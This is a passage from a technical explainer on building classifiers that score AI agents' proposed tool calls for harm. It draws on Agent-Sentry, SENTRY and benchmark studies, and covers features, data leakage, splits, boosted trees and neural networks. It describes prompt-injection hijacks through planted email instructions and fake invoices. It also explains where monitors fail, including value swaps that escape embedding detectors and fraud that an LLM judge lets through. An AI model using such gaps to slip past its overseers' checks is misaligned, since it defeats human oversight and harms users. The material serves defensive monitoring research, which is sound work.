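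These figures are for finished sessions, but an operator who scores proposed actions can count only the calls made so far. The length of the tools' outputs had the largest weight among the ten behavioural features, which seems to reflect how the benchmark's makers generated the data. Features that an attacker controls, such as the length or wording of an email, are weak evidence because the attacker can change them while pursuing the same goal.

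Recording where arguments come from takes more work. A legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted text, so the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging the source of each argument and the later calls that use each result. Because the agent may report an argument's source incorrectly, Sequeira and colleagues also search the untrusted text for each argument's value.

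Text matching can work without any report from the agent. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, links two calls if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier call's response or one of that response's first five words, provided the word has more than four characters. This rule would miss the account number in the invented email because it comes in the third paragraph. A search of the whole email would find it, but an exact search can't trace an amount that the agent calculated from two invoices, and short values such as "100" match by accident.

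Even a correct record of where an action's values came from isn't enough to tell whether the action is harmful. Sequeira and colleagues found that in GitHub and shopping tasks, harmless actions often use values from issue texts and product listings, which outsiders write.

An easy first step in estimating reversibility is to separate tools that change something from tools that only read. Abbasi and colleagues did this by looking for 14 keywords, such as "send", "delete" and "transfer", in the tools' names. Judged against an AI assistant's annotation of the same tools, about 96% of the tools with a keyword did change something, but the keywords found only 44% of the tools that change something. Using the annotations instead made little difference on this benchmark, changing the AUROC of the behavioural features by at most 0.024.

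Tool developers can also declare these properties. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) lists four annotations from the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They mark whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. The annotations require almost no work from the operator, but they are only as reliable as the developer who wrote them. *CAREFUL-Bench* also describes Contract2Tool, a system that infers a tool's effects from its documentation and from records of the environment before and after a call.

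Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a finer scale. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down how the agent could undo the effect and assigns a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for confidence in that judgement. The score then depends on the kind of remedy:

| Remedy | Reversibility score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | *w* |
| The effect is reversible under a condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
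| Another tool compensates for the effect at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The effect is permanent or reaches an outside system | 0 |

With *w* = 1 and a loss of 0.3, a booking that the agent can cancel for a fee would score 0.7. If undoing an action takes several steps, the action gets the lowest score among them. The main drawback is that someone has to repeat the annotation for every new set of tools.

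Kang and colleagues blocked actions based on the reversibility score alone, using a threshold of 0.80, in tau2-bench's simulated customer service tasks. Average task reward rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain and fell in 9. For one model in the retail domain, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the system may also have stopped some damage. But customers often want irreversible actions, which suggests that reversibility works better as one feature among several than as the only reason to block an action.

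Permission features compare the action with what the user or company had allowed beforehand, which covers some of what reversibility leaves out. Examples of these permissions are a spending limit, a list of saved payees and a folder the agent may edit. To calculate the features, the operator needs access to the settings of every connected service, including those that applied at the time of each past action.

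A language model can supply further features. According to Mou and colleagues, a tool call is particularly likely to be unsafe if the user's request is itself harmful or if the proposed action is linked to an attack planted by a third party. Their guard model predicts whether each condition holds before it judges the call. An operator could give these predictions to a classifier as two more numbers, but would have to run a language model for every action.

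Free text can go into the row as word counts, like the last two numbers in the invented record. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in most records. Word counts take little computation to produce, and a person can see which words raised a score. But phrases with similar meanings may share no words, as with "bank details have changed" and "please use our new account", so the classifier has to learn each phrase separately.

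Embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zavrak used a small network that returns 384 numbers per text and cut each text to 512 characters, which could remove the third paragraph of the invented email. Embeddings required more computation than any other part of running the monitor, although an operator can store and reuse them for repeated calls. Privacy may be a greater obstacle, because the classifier has to process the contents of emails and payments.

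Embeddings can also miss small changes that matter. When attackers changed only the arguments of calls, Zavrak's monitor detected 36.8% of the attacked sessions, compared with 86.9% when they changed both arguments and responses. The lower figure is rough because it comes from 57 sessions in a single run. According to Zavrak, the detection rate fell because replacing one value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding. A fraudulent account number in an otherwise ordinary payment is also a single replaced value, so the features for origin and saved payees would still be necessary.

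### Leakage from after the action

A feature may use only information that existed before the action ran. If it uses later information, the classifier trains on clues it won't have when it scores a new action. This fault, called leakage, is easy to overlook because the test set usually has it too, which makes the test results look excellent.

The action's own result is one source of leakage. Zavrak's features include the length and text of every tool response, which is legitimate because the monitor examines sessions after they end. If an operator used these features to check actions before execution, the classifier would be trained on the bank's response to each past payment but have no response for a new one. Responses to earlier calls in the same session are safe to use.

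Leakage can also come from a list that someone updated after the agent proposed the actions. Suppose the bank eventually blocked the accounts behind 400 of the 1,000 harmful actions in the invented log, and no harmless action used a blocked account. If the operator checks every account against today's blocklist, the feature appears to catch 40% of the harmful actions with no false alarms. But the bank blocked those accounts because of these payments, so none of them was on the list when the agent proposed the payments, and the feature would have caught nothing. To avoid this error, the operator needs dated copies of the list and has to check each account against the copy that was current when the agent proposed the action.

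### Splits by time, task and tool

Even if no feature leaks the label, the way an operator splits the log into training and test sets can exaggerate a classifier's performance. Assigning individual actions at random puts related actions in both sets. If a session contains three actions and 80% of the log goes to training, an action in the test set has at least one companion from its own session in the training set 96% of the time. The classifier may then score well by recognising the same account number or unusual sequence of tools, without having learned anything that applies to a new session.

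A split by time uses older actions for training and newer ones for testing, which matches how the operator will use the classifier. TESSERACT, a 2019 study of malware detection cited by Abbasi and colleagues, found that unrealistic splits inflated results in that field. The test period should end early enough that delayed harm has had time to surface.

A split by task puts all sessions with the same task in either the training set or the test set, which gives an estimate of performance on new kinds of request. Benchmarks already number their tasks, but in a real log someone has to group similar requests before splitting. A split by tool does the same with all calls to a given tool, which tests how well the classifier performs on tools absent from the log.

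Zavrak measured the effect of splitting sessions by task, using RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks such as managing calendars and files. There were 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions, or about 55 per task, so under a random split nearly every test session had others from the same task in the training data. The study, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield, compared two sets of features. The first was metadata, which included the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. A hash is a number calculated from a text, and similar texts get unrelated hashes, so it helps a classifier recognise exact repetitions and little else. The second set consisted of embeddings of arguments and responses. The table also includes a result for AgentDrift.

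| Features and benchmark | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, RAS-Eval (Zavrak) | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Embeddings, RAS-Eval (Zavrak) | 0.992 | 0.891 |
| Tool counts, AgentDrift (Abbasi and colleagues) | 0.777 | 0.788 |

On new tasks, the metadata lost about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, and the embeddings lost about a fifth. Zavrak concludes that the metadata classifier had memorised which tools belonged to which task. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the metadata results on new tasks varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

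The embeddings may also have had an unfair advantage. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions came from eight. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but did not rule out that the embeddings captured its writing style.

Tool names can still be useful features on new tasks. On AgentDrift, tool counts did as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, because all tasks within a domain, such as banking or email, share one set of tools and so can't easily be identified by them. Abbasi and colleagues also checked for overlap in the benchmark's fictional users and companies. In the standard split, 99.3% of the test sessions had a fictional setting that also occurred in training, but keeping the training and test settings separate caused no detectable drop in AUROC. An operator can't tell in advance which overlap matters and has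 to compare several splits.

When data come from several sources, the test set should contain whole sources that were left out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, using the internal activity of a language model as features. Six datasets contained only malicious texts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the source. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The study covers prompts, not tool calls, but an operator who combines staged attacks from one source with ordinary sessions from another creates the same problem.

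### Surface cues in benchmarks

Changing how a benchmark is split doesn't help if the same telltale words appear throughout it. Abbasi and colleagues examined recorded AgentDojo sessions, including 2,294 that attackers had hijacked and 392 benign ones. Five fixed strings from the benchmark's attack texts occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. A rule that flags any session containing one of these strings has an AUROC of (0.996 + 1) / 2 = 0.998, without any training. The strings also occurred in 94.7% of the sessions in which the attack had failed, so the rule detects attempted attacks but barely distinguishes those that succeeded from those that failed. A text classifier trained on these sessions can score almost perfectly by learning the benchmark's wording, which real attackers have no reason to use.

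Pinjari and Saint-Germain tried to prevent such shortcuts in AgentDrift by including 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", harmless sessions whose content resembles an attack. In their test, a logistic regression on surface features found 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker for the rest of the session, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent returned to the user's task after one or two hijacked steps. It found 55.4% of attacks overall, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain concluded that a detector would have to model the sequence of actions to find the rest.

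Abbasi and colleagues' result contradicts this conclusion. A TF-IDF classifier that ignored step order reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the same benchmark. The language model that generated the data had used a different template for each category of session. For example, "2026" occurred in 74.2% of the benign training sessions, 4.6% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001 because many other template words separated the categories equally well, so deleting one suspicious word is not enough to make a benchmark a fair test.

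The choice of harmless examples can also make a task too easy. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained classifiers to recognise when a language model was about to fetch a web page for a harmful request. They created the harmless examples by replacing the topic and the requested operation with neutral phrases and removing specific details. A classifier that used only short character sequences from the request reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. As they point out, the comparison was easy because the harmless requests no longer contained the harmful topic.

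GPT-4o then wrote 296 harmless requests on the same topics, with aims such as education or fact-checking. A classifier that used the language model's internal state and was trained only on the original examples flagged 91–100% of these requests. Classifiers retrained with the new requests included caught 98.4–100% of the harmful calls at a 5% false-positive rate, whether they used the internal state or the text alone. These figures may be too favourable, because the requests followed fixed templates and one model wrote all the new harmless ones.

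For the invented payment, comparable harmless examples would be genuine bills from companies that had changed their bank details. If the only emails about new accounts in the log are fraudulent, the classifier may learn to flag any email that mentions one.

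## Training decision trees and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts actions by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Each action ends up in a final group, called a leaf, and its risk score is the share of past actions in that leaf that did harm. Groups A, B and C of the invented log are the leaves of a small tree. Earlier sections took these groups as given, but a training program can find them from the labelled log.

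### Growing a tree on the invented log

The program starts with all 100,000 actions in one group, the root, and looks for the question that best separates harmful actions from harmless ones. To compare questions, it measures how mixed the resulting groups are. A common measure is Gini impurity, which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a popular Python library, defines as the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all classes. With only two labels, and *p* as the share of harmful actions, this becomes

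Gini impurity = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Impurity is 0 if all actions in the group have the same label and 0.5 if half are harmful. At the root it is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

One possible question is whether an argument came from untrusted text. Of the 10,000 actions for which the answer is yes, 8% are harmful, which gives an impurity of 0.1472. Of the other 90,000, 0.22% are harmful, which gives 0.0044. The program weights each group by its size:

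0.1 × 0.1472 + 0.9 × 0.0044 = 0.0187.

The drop from 0.0198 looks small because harm is so rare that even the root is nearly pure, but the program only compares it with the drops from other questions. Suppose 18,000 of the actions in group C use irreversible tools, and 40 of these do harm. Asking about reversibility first would give 20,000 irreversible actions, of which 3.2% are harmful, and 80,000 reversible ones, of which 0.45% are harmful. The weighted impurity would be 0.0196, so the question about untrusted text is better.

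The program then repeats the search within each new group. Among the 10,000 actions with untrusted arguments, a question about reversibility lowers the impurity from 0.147 to 0.123. If the program stops there, the tree has three leaves:

- untrusted argument and irreversible tool (group A): risk score 0.30
- untrusted argument and reversible tool (group B): risk score 0.025
- no untrusted argument (group C): risk score 0.0022

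For a numerical feature, such as payment amount, the program sorts the values and tries a cut-off between each adjacent pair.

Because the program picks the best question at each step without looking ahead, it can miss a pattern that depends on two features together. Suppose an agent copies files within and between a work account and a personal one, and copying does harm only when a file moves from one account to the other. If all four combinations of source and destination are equally common, half the copies from each account are harmful, and so are half the copies to each account. Asking about the source or the destination alone therefore doesn't lower the impurity, and the program has no basis for choosing either question. The operator can fix this by adding a feature that records whether the two accounts differ.

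### Depth, leaf size and overfitting

The program could keep splitting. For example, splitting group A by whether the user had saved the recipient or account would lower its impurity from 0.42 to 0.28, using the rates of 4% and 56% assumed earlier. But with enough questions, a tree can isolate single actions, such as a payment of exactly 184.50 in the third step of a session, and give each a score of 0 or 1. Such a tree makes no errors on its training data but many on new actions, which is called overfitting.

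Two settings limit a tree's growth. The first is its maximum depth, the number of questions between the root and the furthest leaf. Each extra level can double the number of leaves. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, which in the invented log would each hold about 98 actions on average, about one of them harmful.

The second setting is the minimum number of actions in a leaf. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a depth of 3 and a minimum of five, but five is too few when harm is rare. If the true rate of harm is 1%, a leaf of five actions has about a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful action, which would give the leaf a score of at least 0.2. In a leaf of 1,000 actions, the score would usually be between 0.004 and 0.016.

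Operators usually choose these settings by cross-validation. They divide the training set into, say, five parts, or "folds", train on four, count errors on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each fold once. They keep the settings with the fewest errors and don't use the real test set until the end.

Trees have some weaknesses that no settings remove. A tree gives every action in a leaf the same score, so it can't extrapolate. A payment ten times larger than any in the log gets the same score as the largest past payments that share its other features. Trees are also unstable, because a small change in the log can change an early question and everything below it.

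A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees. The program trains each tree on a random sample of the actions, drawn with replacement, and usually lets it use only a random selection of features. Chance patterns differ from sample to sample, so they partly cancel out in the average. Systematic labelling errors don't cancel, because nearly every sample contains them. A forest is also harder to read than a single tree, which a person can check rule by rule.

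### How boosting works

Boosted trees and random forests are both collections of trees and differ only in how they are trained, according to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*. A random forest trains its trees independently, whereas boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the implementation that both Agent-Sentry and Royal Bank of Canada's SENTRY use.

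The outputs of many trees can add up to any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Boosting therefore adds the outputs on the scale of log-odds, *z*, and converts the total to a probability, *p*:

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and so *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The training program tries to reduce the log loss. With *y* = 1 for a harmful action and *y* = 0 for a harmless one, the loss for one action is

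loss = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*).

A harmful action with a score of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a score of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. To find out how the loss changes as *z* rises, the program takes two derivatives with respect to *z*:

- the gradient, *g* = *p* − *y*
- the second derivative, *h* = *p*(1 − *p*)

The gradient is the error. For a harmful action with a score of 0.01, it is −0.99, so raising *z* would reduce the loss. For a harmless action with the same score, it is 0.01. The second derivative measures how quickly the gradient changes.

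Suppose a new tree adds the same value, *w*, to the log-odds of every action in a leaf. The total loss for that leaf then changes by approximately

*w* × sum(*g*) + ½*w*² × sum(*h*).

Chen and Guestrin add a penalty of ½λ*w*², where the operator chooses λ (lambda), to discourage large values. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, so sum(*g*) + *w*(sum(*h*) + λ) = 0, and the best leaf value is

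*w* = −sum(*g*) / (sum(*h*) + λ).

Google's *Gradient boosting (optional unit)* presents this as a step of Newton's method, a standard way to minimize a function. The program then multiplies *w* by a learning rate, often 0.1, so that no single tree has too much influence.

In the invented log, the program can start by scoring every action 0.01, the overall rate of harm, which is −4.595 in log-odds. In group A, 600 of the 2,000 actions are harmful. The group's gradients add up to 2,000 × 0.01 − 600 = −580, and its second derivatives to 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 19.8. With λ = 1, the leaf value is 580 / 20.8 = 27.9. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to 2.79, so the group's log-odds rise to −1.81 and its score to 0.14. The table repeats this calculation for all three groups and shows what happens if every later tree has the same three leaves.

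| Group in the invented log | Sum of *g* | Sum of *h* | Leaf value *w* | Score after 1 tree | After 10 trees | After 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −580 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 14.1% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
| B | −120 | 79.2 | 1.50 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| C | 700 | 891 | −0.78 | 0.93% | 0.50% | 0.22% |

The scores approach the rates of harm in the labels. The learning rate matters when harm is rare. Without it, the first tree in this example would have raised group A's log-odds by the full 27.9, giving a score of almost exactly 1. XGBoost can also cap leaf values, and its documentation suggests a cap between 1 and 10 when one class is extremely rare.

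The sums of *g* and *h* also determine which questions a tree asks. For each possible split, the program calculates how much it would reduce the loss:

gain = ½ [*G*_L² / (*H*_L + λ) + *G*_R² / (*H*_R + λ) − (*G*_L + *G*_R)² / (*H*_L + *H*_R + λ)] − γ

*G* and *H* are the sums of *g* and *h*, L and R stand for the left and right groups, and γ (gamma) is a fixed amount subtracted from the gain for each extra leaf. A split with negative gain isn't worth making. In the first tree, with γ = 0, the gain is about 2,700 for the question about untrusted text and about 600 for reversibility, so boosting starts with the same question as the tree built using Gini impurity.

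XGBoost sets a minimum for the sum of *h* in each leaf, 1 by default, instead of a minimum number of actions. At a score of 0.01, each action contributes 0.0099, so a leaf needs at least 102 actions. At a score of 0.30, each contributes 0.21, so five are enough. Because harmful actions are rare, many operators give them extra weight in training. The extra weight multiplies their contributions, which permits much smaller leaves. It also raises the scores above the true rates of harm.

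Like a single tree, boosted trees can overfit, because later trees increasingly fit chance patterns. To reduce overfitting, an operator can limit the number and depth of trees and restrict each tree to a random subset of features. Chen and Guestrin report that, according to users, sampling features prevents overfitting even better than sampling training examples.

Their method can also handle missing values, which are common in logs that cover several versions of an agent. At each question, the program tries sending all actions with a missing value to one side and then the other, and keeps the better choice. The tree can therefore learn to predict risk from the fact that a value is missing. For example, if the operator began recording the sources of arguments just before staging a series of attacks, a missing source would mark an action as old and therefore probably harmless.

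### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry is the most detailed example of boosted trees for agent actions. Sequeira and colleagues designed it to stop actions that an attacker has planted in the data an agent reads. It represents each run of the agent as a provenance graph, in which the points are the user's request and every tool call. Each argument of a call is linked to the points that supplied its value. For example, if an agent reads an email and then pays the account number it finds there, a link runs from the email call to the payment.

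To build the graph, Agent-Sentry adds fields to each tool's format. The agent must use these fields to report where a value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system removes the fields before the tool runs.

Each action has its own label. In runs where an attack succeeded, an action counts as malicious only if its tool and arguments match the attacker's goal. The agent's legitimate work in the same run counts as benign, which avoids the problem of copying one label to a whole session. Sequeira and colleagues kept only runs in which the agent either completed the user's task or carried out the attacker's goal. The trees therefore learned to recognise successful hijacking but had no examples of the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branches.

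The classifier calculates 17 features from the graph for each action.

| Family | Number | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 5 | the action's position, how many calls came before it, and how many different tools they used |
| Data flow | 5 | the shares of arguments from untrusted sources and from the user's request, the longest chain of untrusted sources, and the variety of sources |
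| Information flow | 6 | how many arguments are sensitive, such as recipients and passwords, and how many of those come from untrusted sources or don't appear in the request |
| Value tracing | 1 | how many values appear word for word in untrusted text, whatever source the agent reported |

None of the features contains the wording of an email or web page, so an attacker can't lower the score just by rephrasing the planted instruction. In a test with three styles of instruction, the system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks, although two of the styles had fewer than 80 attacks each.

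The classifier consists of 100 trees of depth 4, with a learning rate of 0.1 and extra weight to balance the two classes. Sequeira and colleagues didn't tune these settings. The system allows actions with a score below 0.33 and blocks those with a score of 0.66 or more. It treats the rest as ambiguous and checks them in two further steps:

1. An allowlist contains values that earlier benign runs used for particular arguments, such as the recipients of emails. The system allows an action if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. Free text and web addresses are never on the list because they change with almost every call.
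2. An LLM judge decides the remaining cases. It receives the user's request, the proposed action, the sources of its arguments, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from the untrusted text. Its prompt tells it to block values that come from an instruction to the agent, and to allow values from ordinary content that serves the user's request.

The invented water bill would probably reach the judge. Both genuine and hijacked payments can use account numbers from emails, and this number is new, so it can't be on the allowlist. The user asked for the payment, and the email describes a change of bank details without instructing the agent, so the judge would probably allow the payment even if the email were fraudulent. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number.

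The evaluation used five-fold cross-validation on 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. The benign runs came from 757 tasks that a language model generated and from 3,734 rewordings of those tasks. All versions of a task stayed in the same fold. The trees alone decided 96.1% of actions, the allowlist decided 0.8%, and the judge decided the remaining 3.1%.

Overall, the system allowed 96.4% of benign runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, but results varied between the seven agents in the test. The system blocked 90.3% of attacks on the shopping agent, where the judge decided 15% of actions, and 98.7% of attacks on the banking agent, where the judge decided 1%. The overall figure of 3.1% for the judge's share of actions seems to pool the actions of all seven agents, since the plain average of their shares is 4.3%.

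The results also depend on the benchmark's design, which combines a fixed set of attack goals with every user task. The test folds therefore contained new requests, but their attack goals had probably appeared in the training data. The system performed much worse on runs from another set of tasks. The evaluation replayed recorded runs, so attackers could not adapt to the defence.

Comparing Agent-Sentry with Progent, which limits tools and arguments by written policies, suggests why the features about sources help. On the same runs, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of benign runs through. In one set of tasks, the same email address was a legitimate recipient in some requests and the attacker's target in others. A list of permitted addresses must either include it and let the attack through, or exclude it and block legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can treat the two cases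 differently because it records whether the address came from the user or from something the agent read.

### SENTRY

SENTRY, Royal Bank of Canada's model for proposed IT changes, is unrelated to Agent-Sentry and has far fewer harmful examples to learn from. Arulpragasam and colleagues found about 183 changes between January 2021 and June 2026 that had caused major incidents. They added other changes that had caused minor incidents or none, so that these made up roughly 80% of the data.

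The model has 28 features. They describe the affected application, the systems that depend on it, its past incidents, the type of change and the proposed change's similarity to earlier ones. The similarity feature is a way to use free text, such as the plan for carrying out a change or reversing it, without giving the trees hundreds of numbers. The system searches past changes both by embeddings and by shared words, and gives each match a weight:

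weight = 0.4 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6 / (60 + rank by words).

The feature takes the 100 best matches, multiplies each match's weight by points for the severity of any incident the past change caused, and adds up the results. A match that ranks first in both searches gets a weight of 1/61, and one that ranks hundredth in both gets 1/160. Because the first weight is only 2.6 times the second, the feature depends more on the whole set of matches than on one very similar case. An earlier version gave the trees a compressed embedding directly, but those numbers crowded out the other features and lowered accuracy, and the people approving changes couldn't interpret them.

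An agent operator could build the same kind of feature by searching the log for actions similar to the proposed one and counting how many caused harm. For the invented water bill, the search might find earlier emails about changed bank details and what happened to the payments.

Arulpragasam and colleagues chose the model's settings by comparing 60 combinations with cross-validation. The final model caught 63% of the incident-causing changes in the test set, while the bank's existing questionnaire, which the person requesting a change fills in, caught about 20%. The team doesn't report how many harmless changes the questionnaire flagged, so it may have caught fewer incidents partly because it flagged fewer changes overall. A fair comparison would have both methods raise the same number of false alarms.

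The 63% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 35 incident-causing changes. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 77%.

A more serious concern is that the model may have trained on changes made after those in the test set. The team used a stratified split, which keeps the proportion of harmful changes equal in the training and test sets, but they don't describe it as chronological.

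The team also calculated the features of past changes by querying live databases. They excluded later changes from the similarity search but mention no such filter for the other features. One important feature, `p2_2yr`, appears to count an application's serious incidents over two years. If the query counted back from the present, the total for a recent change could include the incident the model was supposed to predict. The similarity search could also leak information, because a change opened earlier may have caused its incident after the new change was proposed. It is unclear from the published description whether either leak occurred, so the AUROC of 0.87 may be too high.

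### What feature attributions tell a reviewer

A reviewer cannot read 100 trees to see why an action was flagged, so they need a shorter explanation. A feature attribution splits the difference between the action's score and the average score into a contribution from each feature. SENTRY shows its users these contributions, such as +0.048 for similarity to past changes.

A common method uses SHAP values, which come from a solution in game theory to the problem of dividing a payoff fairly among the members of a team. The blogger erikolofharald (2019), in *XGBoost*, explains that a feature's effect depends on which other features the calculation has already taken into account. The method therefore averages over all possible orders. For a feature *i* out of *n*, its value is

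φ_i = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* is any set of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *f*(*S*) is the average score when only the features in *S* are known.

The three-leaf tree on the invented log has only two features, so they can become known in only two orders. The average score is 0.010 when neither feature is known, 0.080 when only the untrusted argument is known, 0.032 when only the irreversible tool is known, and 0.300 when both are known.

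| Order | Contribution of untrusted argument | Contribution of irreversible tool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted argument first | 0.080 − 0.010 = 0.070 | 0.300 − 0.080 = 0.220 |
| Irreversible tool first | 0.300 − 0.032 = 0.268 | 0.032 − 0.010 = 0.022 |
| Average | 0.169 | 0.121 |

The two averages add up to 0.29, the difference between the action's score of 0.30 and the average score of 0.01. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* describes the same property for its product. The reviewer learns that the score is high mainly because of where an argument came from, and can start by checking the account number with the supplier.

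XGBoost normally calculates such contributions in log-odds, so they can't be read as percentage points. A contribution of 0.048 would raise a score of 0.30 by about one percentage point and a score of 0.01 by about 0.05 percentage points.

An attribution explains the classifier's score, not why an action would do harm. All 2,000 actions in group A have the same two features and so get the same explanation, although 1,400 of them are harmless. Changing a feature also doesn't necessarily make the action safer. If the user pasted a fraudster's account number into the request, the argument would no longer come from untrusted text and the score would fall, but the money would still go to the fraudster.

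Overlapping features also split the contribution to the score. In the invented payment example, one feature measures the share of arguments found only in untrusted text, and another records whether the account number is one of them. Each might get a modest contribution, even if the origin of the account number is the main reason for the score.

Developers can use attributions to look for faults in the classifier. If a feature such as today's blocklist contributes far more than expected, it may contain information from after the action. SENTRY's developers also ranked features by their total gain over all trees. The type of change came first with 15.3%, and similarity to past changes came fourth with 4.9%. Such a ranking describes the whole model, so it doesn't explain individual scores. It also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

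It is unclear how much attributions improve people's decisions. At Royal Bank of Canada, about four approvers review each change, and a review takes 10 minutes on average. Arulpragasam and colleagues expect explanations to help these approvers, but they don't report testing whether approvers who received explanations made better decisions than those who didn't.

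## Training neural networks, and how they compare with trees

A neural network calculates a risk score from weighted sums of its inputs, and training sets the weights. A tree splits the logged actions on one feature at a time, while a network can combine many features at once and learn directly from text or a sequence of calls. Networks usually need more data and more careful training than trees, so it matters whether they predict harm better.

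### From logistic regression to a hidden layer

Logistic regression is the simplest starting point. Its weighted sum of features, plus a constant, gives the log-odds *z*, which it converts to a probability *p* with the same formula as boosting. In the invented log, let *u* be 1 if an argument came from untrusted text and *r* be 1 if the tool is irreversible. Otherwise they are 0. The model is then

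*z* = *b* + *w*_u × *u* + *w*_r × *r*.

Training looks for the constant and weights with the lowest log loss, which people who work on neural networks usually call cross-entropy. It does so by gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × average of (*p* − *y*) × feature,

where *p* − *y* is the same error as in boosting. Suppose the program starts by scoring every action 0.01. It then expects 100 harmful actions among the 10,000 with untrusted arguments, but there are 800. The average gradient for *w*_u over the whole log is (100 − 800) / 100,000 = −0.007, so with a learning rate of 1 the weight rises by 0.007. The steps are small because harm is rare, and training takes many of them. Adam, a popular variant, speeds this up by adjusting the step size for each weight.

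Training on the invented log ends near *z* = −7.04 + 3.78*u* + 2.17*r*. The table compares the resulting scores with the true rates of harm. It splits group C by reversibility, using the earlier assumption that 18,000 of its actions use irreversible tools and 40 of those cause harm.

| Actions in the invented log | True share harmful | Logistic regression | One hidden unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
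| A: untrusted argument, irreversible tool | 30% | 25.2% | 30% |
| B: untrusted argument, reversible tool | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| C, irreversible tool | 0.22% | 0.76% | 0.22% |
| C, reversible tool | 0.22% | 0.09% | 0.22% |

Logistic regression fits badly because it adds 2.17 to the log-odds of every irreversible action, regardless of where the arguments came from. In the log, irreversibility raises the risk only when an argument is untrusted. The model predicts 137 harmful actions among the 18,000 group C actions that use irreversible tools, but the log contains only 40. The AUROC is still 0.88 because the scores rank the three groups correctly, but they overstate some risks and understate others.

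A hidden layer can correct this. It consists of units that each calculate a weighted sum of the features and replace a negative result with zero. The invented log needs only one such unit:

*z* = −6.107 + 2.443*u* + 2.816 × max(0, *u* + *r* − 1).

The last term is zero unless both features are 1. The log-odds are therefore −6.107 in group C, −3.664 in group B and −0.848 in group A, which correspond to probabilities of 0.22%, 2.5% and 30%. A tree with two splits gives the same result, and an operator could get it from logistic regression by adding a feature for "untrusted and irreversible". With a hidden layer, training can find such combinations without anyone having to think of them.

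The program trains the weights that lead into a hidden unit by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus. For the weight between *u* and the unit above, the gradient is (*p* − *y*) × 2.816 × *u* if the unit's output is positive, and 0 otherwise. A harmful action in group A with a score of 0.30 gives a gradient of −0.70 × 2.816 = −1.97, so training would increase the weight. Actions in groups B and C don't affect the weight because the unit's output for them is zero.

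Real networks have far more weights. Zavrak trained a plain network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with 128 hidden units on 1,536 numbers per session. Its first layer has about 197,000 weights, or 45 for every session in the benchmark. To limit overfitting, Zavrak stopped training when performance on a separate validation set no longer improved, and randomly switched off 30% of the units at each training step (dropout).

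Neural networks are also harder to train when harmful actions are rare. Each training step usually uses a small batch of examples, 64 in Zavrak's case, and in the invented log 53% of random batches that size would contain no harmful action. Operators can give harmful actions extra weight or sample them more often, but both methods distort the scores, as they do with trees.

A network with a hidden layer may also end up with different weights each time it is trained, depending on its random starting values. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because its loss has a single lowest point on a log like this one.

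### Recurrent models and DreamGuard

A tree can use earlier calls only through features that someone has designed, such as the number of calls so far. A recurrent network learns its own summary of the session. It stores the summary as a fixed-length list of numbers, the state, and updates it after every call. In a common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update is

new state = (1 − *g*) × old state + *g* × candidate state.

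The network calculates the candidate state and the gate *g* from the old state and the latest call. Each number in *g* is between 0 and 1, and where it is close to 0, the state keeps information from early calls. The computation per call does not grow with the length of the session.

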